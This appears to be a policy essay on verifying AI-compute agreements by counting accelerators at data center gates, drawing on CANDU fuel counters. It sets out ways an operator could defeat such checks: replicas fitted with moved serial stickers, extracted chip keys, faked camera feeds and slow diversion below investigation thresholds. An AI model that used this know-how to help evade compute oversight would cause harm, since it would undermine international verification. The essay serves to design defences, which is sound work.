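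*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes 46 percent of the maintenance tickets in a ByteDance cluster to software and 13 percent to the building or its environment. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers at Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois, clear many serious errors by resetting the accelerator or rebooting its server, and replace accelerators that repeatedly report failed memory repairs.

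The assumption that accelerators cross one at a time may also be wrong. If 96 accelerators fail each week, each in a different tray of four, and technicians exchange whole trays, 384 accelerators leave. The log would then have to record what each tray contains, just as inspectors at Bruce A had to know that each push moved two bundles. If technicians repair the trays on site, far fewer accelerators leave.

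Two much larger movements need separate accounts. The first is the initial delivery of all 100,000 accelerators. Spread over 26 weeks, it brings in about 53 racks a week, holding about 3,850 accelerators. The second comes when the operator later replaces the whole stock with a newer model, so that 100,000 accelerators leave and 100,000 arrive. Routine replacement would take 20 years to produce those 200,000 crossings.

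The evidence conflicts on how often this happens. Tom's Hardware reports that an unnamed Google architect expected accelerators to last only one to three years. But according to the blogger Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Either way, inspectors would know about a complete refit in advance and could send extra staff.

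### What carries over from the fuel counters

At a CANDU station, the fuel is too radioactive to carry by hand, so it has to move by shielded machine through a few ports. A data center can also have few openings, but a technician can carry an accelerator by hand through any of them, whether a loading dock, a staff entrance or a fire door.

Inspectors would therefore have to create the restricted path with fences, door alarms and searches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests borrowing design information verification from the IAEA, whose inspectors compare a building with its declared plans. The comparison could reveal an undeclared opening. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also calls for continuous monitoring of who enters and leaves, and which devices they handle inside.

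The analogy fails because irradiated fuel emits gamma rays whether or not the operator cooperates, while a boxed accelerator emits nothing that distinguishes it from a power supply. A label scanner counts only the accelerators that somebody presents to it.

The inspectors' workload would therefore depend on how many items large enough to hold an accelerator pass through the gate, including bags, tools and spare parts. In Meta's training run on about 32,000 accelerators, faulty drives, network switches and cables caused 66 interruptions, compared with 214 from the accelerators and their memory. Replacement drives, switches and cables would go through the same gate, and some come in boxes that could hold an accelerator.

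Sensing direction is much easier. Two light beams in a row would show which way a package moved, just as the order of the Geiger counters' signals does for a bundle. A small chamber with two doors that never open together would also keep packages apart. Direction errors are worth some expense to prevent, because a departure logged as an arrival makes the site's calculated stock wrong by two, while a missed departure makes it wrong by one.

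An accelerator gate could identify each accelerator that passes through it, unlike a bundle counter, which detects radiation but doesn't read the bundle's serial number. Accelerators have serial numbers, and advanced ones each contain a unique cryptographic key as well. The log could therefore show that a particular accelerator left for repair in March and came back in May.

For a second count, inspectors could use the racks. If each working accelerator answers a network query with its own key, they can compare the number of answers with the gate balance, which is the opening stock plus arrivals minus departures:

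accelerators outside the racks = gate balance − accelerators that answer

Suppose a data center starts the week with a balance of 100,500 accelerators, with 100,000 responding from the racks and 500 spares in a store. During the week, technicians remove 96 faulty accelerators from the racks, install 80 spares and send 60 of the faulty ones off site, and no new ones arrive. The gate balance falls to 100,440 and the number responding falls to 99,984, so the store should hold the difference, 456. If inspectors find only 440 there, 16 are missing.

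This comparison serves the same purpose as matching the core and port counts at a CANDU station. It works only if inspectors, not the operator, control the queries and check the responses, because a list from the operator's management software is just another declaration. A faulty accelerator may not respond even though it is still in its rack, so inspectors would need to check any position that doesn't respond before concluding that an accelerator was missing.

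Comparing counts with declarations is the part of the nuclear system that carries over best to accelerators. It would also fill a gap in American export enforcement. Avellar and Grunewald point out that enforcement records show cumulative shipments, not what a site holds now. Inspectors could compare the gate log with the operator's notices of transfer and with the manufacturer's records of sales and repairs. The manufacturer's figures would be valuable for the same reason Canada's shipping figures were at KANUPP, and would lose their value in the same way if the state began to make its own accelerators.

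Some mismatches are inevitable, and *A system overview* points out that a mismatch alone does not show whether the cause was a malfunction or cheating. The monitoring deters very little if the operator can blame every mismatch on faulty equipment, but the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a violation. The draft therefore recommends that both sides agree beforehand on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that ends with a finding of error or intent.

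### Substitutes for a radiation signal

Serial numbers are the cheapest substitute, but an American case illustrates their weakness. In 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against three men over servers allegedly sent to China without a licence (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). According to the indictment, they staged thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses to deceive the manufacturer's auditors. Before a government inspection, one of them and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto replicas. The defendants are presumed innocent.

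An inspector who counted boxes and read stickers in such a warehouse could have found the right total and the right serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to look for tampered labels and check that the equipment works. For stronger proof, they suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and then testing an accelerator's cryptographic identity while it is powered on.

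In such a test, the inspector's computer sends the accelerator a random number. The accelerator signs it with a secret key that should never leave the chip, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A replica without a key can't produce a valid signature, and a recording of an old answer won't work because the number is new each time.

This suits arrivals well, since a new accelerator should work. Departures are harder, because many of the accelerators that leave are faulty and may be unable to answer. Inspectors need to know that each arriving accelerator is genuine, because an operator could divert the real ones and fill a rack with replicas. They also need to know that no accelerator left unrecorded, and that those recorded as faulty reached the repair centre or were destroyed. Even a correct count at the gate can't confirm what happened to the faulty accelerators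 after they left.

The method also depends on protecting the keys. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted a chip's key could falsify its location, and the same would apply to its identity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against physical attacks by well-resourced opponents, possibly including states, as an open problem. *A system overview* would not rely on hardware keys or seals alone, and assumes that people or cameras also guard the equipment.

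Weighing and X-ray imaging don't require the chip to do anything, so they would work on faulty accelerators. Inspectors used both at the missile factories, but neither is among the ten methods that Avellar and Grunewald assess for accelerators. Estimates of how well they would work therefore rest mostly on physics and guesswork.

Suppose a tray with four accelerators weighs 30 kg, and each accelerator weighs 1 kg with its cooling plate. A scale accurate to 50 grams would show that one was missing. On a rack of 1,400 kg, a scale accurate to 0.1 percent could be wrong by 1.4 kg, which is more than the weight of an accelerator. Weighing is therefore more useful for small packages, and even there it shows only that the mass is right.

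An X-ray could show how many large chips are on a tray without opening it, though metal cooling plates might obscure them. It could not show whether a chip worked, and the owner might refuse it to protect secrets, as the Soviet Union did at Votkinsk. Both methods seem most promising for clearing boxes that supposedly contain no accelerators, because inspectors would only have to rule out an accelerator, not identify the contents precisely.

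In a location check, a trusted server sends a message to an accelerator and measures how long the signed answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so an answer that returns after one millisecond can't have come from more than 100 km away. Moving the accelerator one kilometre farther from the server would add only about 0.01 milliseconds to the round trip, which ordinary network delays can easily hide. The method can therefore indicate which region an accelerator is in, but not whether it is inside or outside the data center gate.

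According to Avellar and Grunewald, a rudimentary version has worked on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. They put the cost at less than $1 million for the software on the chips, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. They rate it as highly effective, but acknowledge that someone could manipulate the delays or take over a server. It also works only when an accelerator has power and a network connection, so it cannot track one in a crate. A gate count and a location check would work well together, since the gate records the departure and the location check can show where the accelerator starts working again.

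### What a small error rate means

At 5 percent a year, the imaginary site has 5,000 departures and 5,000 arrivals, or 10,000 crossings. If the counter misses each with a probability of 0.1 percent, independently of the others, then:

- expected misses = 10,000 × 0.001 = 10
- standard deviation = √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 3.2

In about 95 years out of 100, the counter would miss between 4 and 16 crossings. A missed arrival makes the calculated stock one too low and a missed departure makes it one too high, so the errors partly cancel. With about five of each, the error in the calculated stock averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 3.

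During initial delivery, no accelerators are leaving, so errors in counting departures can't offset errors in counting arrivals. If 100,000 accelerators arrived separately, the counter would miss about 100, with a standard deviation of 10. If they arrive in racks of 72 and the counter misses one rack in a thousand, it still misses 100 accelerators on average, but 72 at a time. It has about a 25 percent chance of missing no racks and a 40 percent chance of missing two or more. Inspectors should therefore check the whole stock once delivery ends and use that as the opening balance.

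All these figures describe accidental errors, not deliberate concealment. If a method of concealment works every time, the counter misses 100 percent of the accelerators hidden that way, however well it performs on the other 10,000 crossings. The figures also exclude any accelerator that leaves through an unmonitored exit, because the counter had no chance to record it.

Inspectors could estimate how often concealment would succeed by asking a test team to smuggle accelerators past the gate. If all of 60 independent attempts failed, the inspectors could be 95 percent confident that the success rate was below about 5 percent (3 ÷ 60, by the statistical "rule of three"). This limit would apply only to the methods the team tried, and a cheater might think of another.

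### How many accelerators a rule has to protect

How serious ten misses are depends on the agreement. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty applies to groups with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, while Baker treated 10,000 accelerators as the smallest serious violation. The table compares these numbers, and one in between, with a year of routine traffic.

| Accelerators that would matter | Share of 5,000 departures | Compared with the standard deviation of 3 |
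|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.3% | About 5 times as large |
| 1,000 | 20% | About 300 times as large |
| 10,000 | 200% | About 3,000 times as large |

To divert 10,000 accelerators through the gate in a year, the operator would have to triple the number of departures, which even a poor counter would reveal. Diverting 16 would involve only 0.3 percent of the departures. To obtain a significant quantity from a CANDU reactor in a year, a diverter would need 3.5 percent, about ten times that share. But the comparison depends on the replacement rate. At 0.45 percent a year, the site would have only 450 departures, and 16 would be 3.6 percent of them.

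A loss of 16 would still stand out from random error in a single year's balance, as long as inspectors had an accurate physical inventory to compare it with. If the counter's miss rate were 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the standard deviation would rise to about 10, and a loss of 16 could easily be due to chance.

A diverter could also take fewer accelerators at a time. Suppose inspectors investigate only when the year's difference exceeds 10. A diverter who took eight a year would stay below that limit and have 16 after two years. By then, the standard deviation of the combined balance would have risen only to about 4.5, so a shortage of 16 would be hard to explain as chance. Inspectors should therefore keep adding up the yearly differences, even after they correct the stock figure.

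### Inventories, seals and cameras

A periodic inventory limits how long an error can remain in the balance. It also has to be very accurate, since 16 accelerators are only 0.016 percent of the stock. A scan that failed to read 0.1 percent of the labels would make 100 accelerators appear to be missing. But it would also produce their serial numbers, so inspectors could look for each of them by hand.

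Random sampling is cheaper, but not for such small losses. Inspectors would need to ask to see about 13,400 of 100,000 accelerators to have a 90 percent chance of choosing at least one of 16 missing ones. If 1,000 were missing, about 230 would be enough.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a variation in which the owner has to send randomly chosen accelerators to an American embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. Meeting the short deadline is meant to show that the accelerators were already in the country. At a site with a monitored gate, the owner could instead bring them to an inspection bench at the gate, which would be faster and avoid the risks of shipping.

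Seals would save much of this work if racks stayed closed. An inspector who finds an intact seal on a rack of 72 has good reason not to recount it. But technicians have to open racks for repairs, while a sealed stack of spent fuel can stay untouched for years. With 5,000 replacements spread randomly over 1,389 racks, each rack needs an average of 3.6 a year. The share that needs none is

*e*^(−3.6) ≈ 2.7 percent

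or about 38 racks. Almost every seal would be broken within the year. At a replacement rate of 0.45 percent, about 72 percent of the racks would need no new accelerator, though technicians would still open some of them to replace drives and cables. Seals are therefore worth much more at a site with reliable equipment, or on smaller compartments that technicians rarely have to open.

Cameras cover the time between a rack's opening and the accelerator's arrival at the gate. They could show that a technician took a tray to the repair room rather than to an unmonitored door. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends tamper-evident cameras. Avellar and Grunewald add that each camera should be in view of another, which would record any attempt to tamper with it. Because AI can now replace a live feed with a convincing fake, they also suggest combining cameras with the laser curtains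 the IAEA uses, so that a forger would have to deceive two kinds of sensor at once.

A camera gives an inspector little protection against a cheating site owner if only the owner can check its pictures. In the alleged server scheme, for example, prosecutors say that surveillance cameras recorded the preparation of the replicas.

### What a perfect count leaves unknown

Even if every count is right and all 100,000 accelerators are where they should be, they could still be training a prohibited AI system. The same hardware can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an existing one, and nothing crosses the gate when the operator switches between them. A fuel bundle, by contrast, must leave the station before its plutonium can be extracted.

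The users may not be on the site either. A company in another country can rent accelerators and download the finished model over a network. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat the location of the chips, the identity of their users and the purpose of the work as separate matters to verify. They propose that auditors also check how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer.

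Instruments outside the building can supply some evidence of how the accelerators are used. Scher and colleagues mention electricity, heat and network traffic, but think reasonable assurance would probably require a combination of cameras, inspectors and mechanisms on the chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe hardware that could report how much computing a training run used or show which accelerators are connected to each other. The connections matter because a large training run needs many accelerators that can exchange data quickly.

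*A system overview* proposes recording the traffic on the data center's internal network. The operator would keep the data, and the inspectors would receive only hashes, short codes that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. Inspectors could later choose random periods and have the operator submit the corresponding data to a secure computer, which would disclose only whether the work complied with the rules. The draft presents this as a design for others to criticise. Checking the work is much harder than counting accelerators, but it still depends on the count, because inspectors can't check the work of accelerators they don't know about.

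A gate count cannot reveal hidden data centers. To find them, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends satellite images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious sites.
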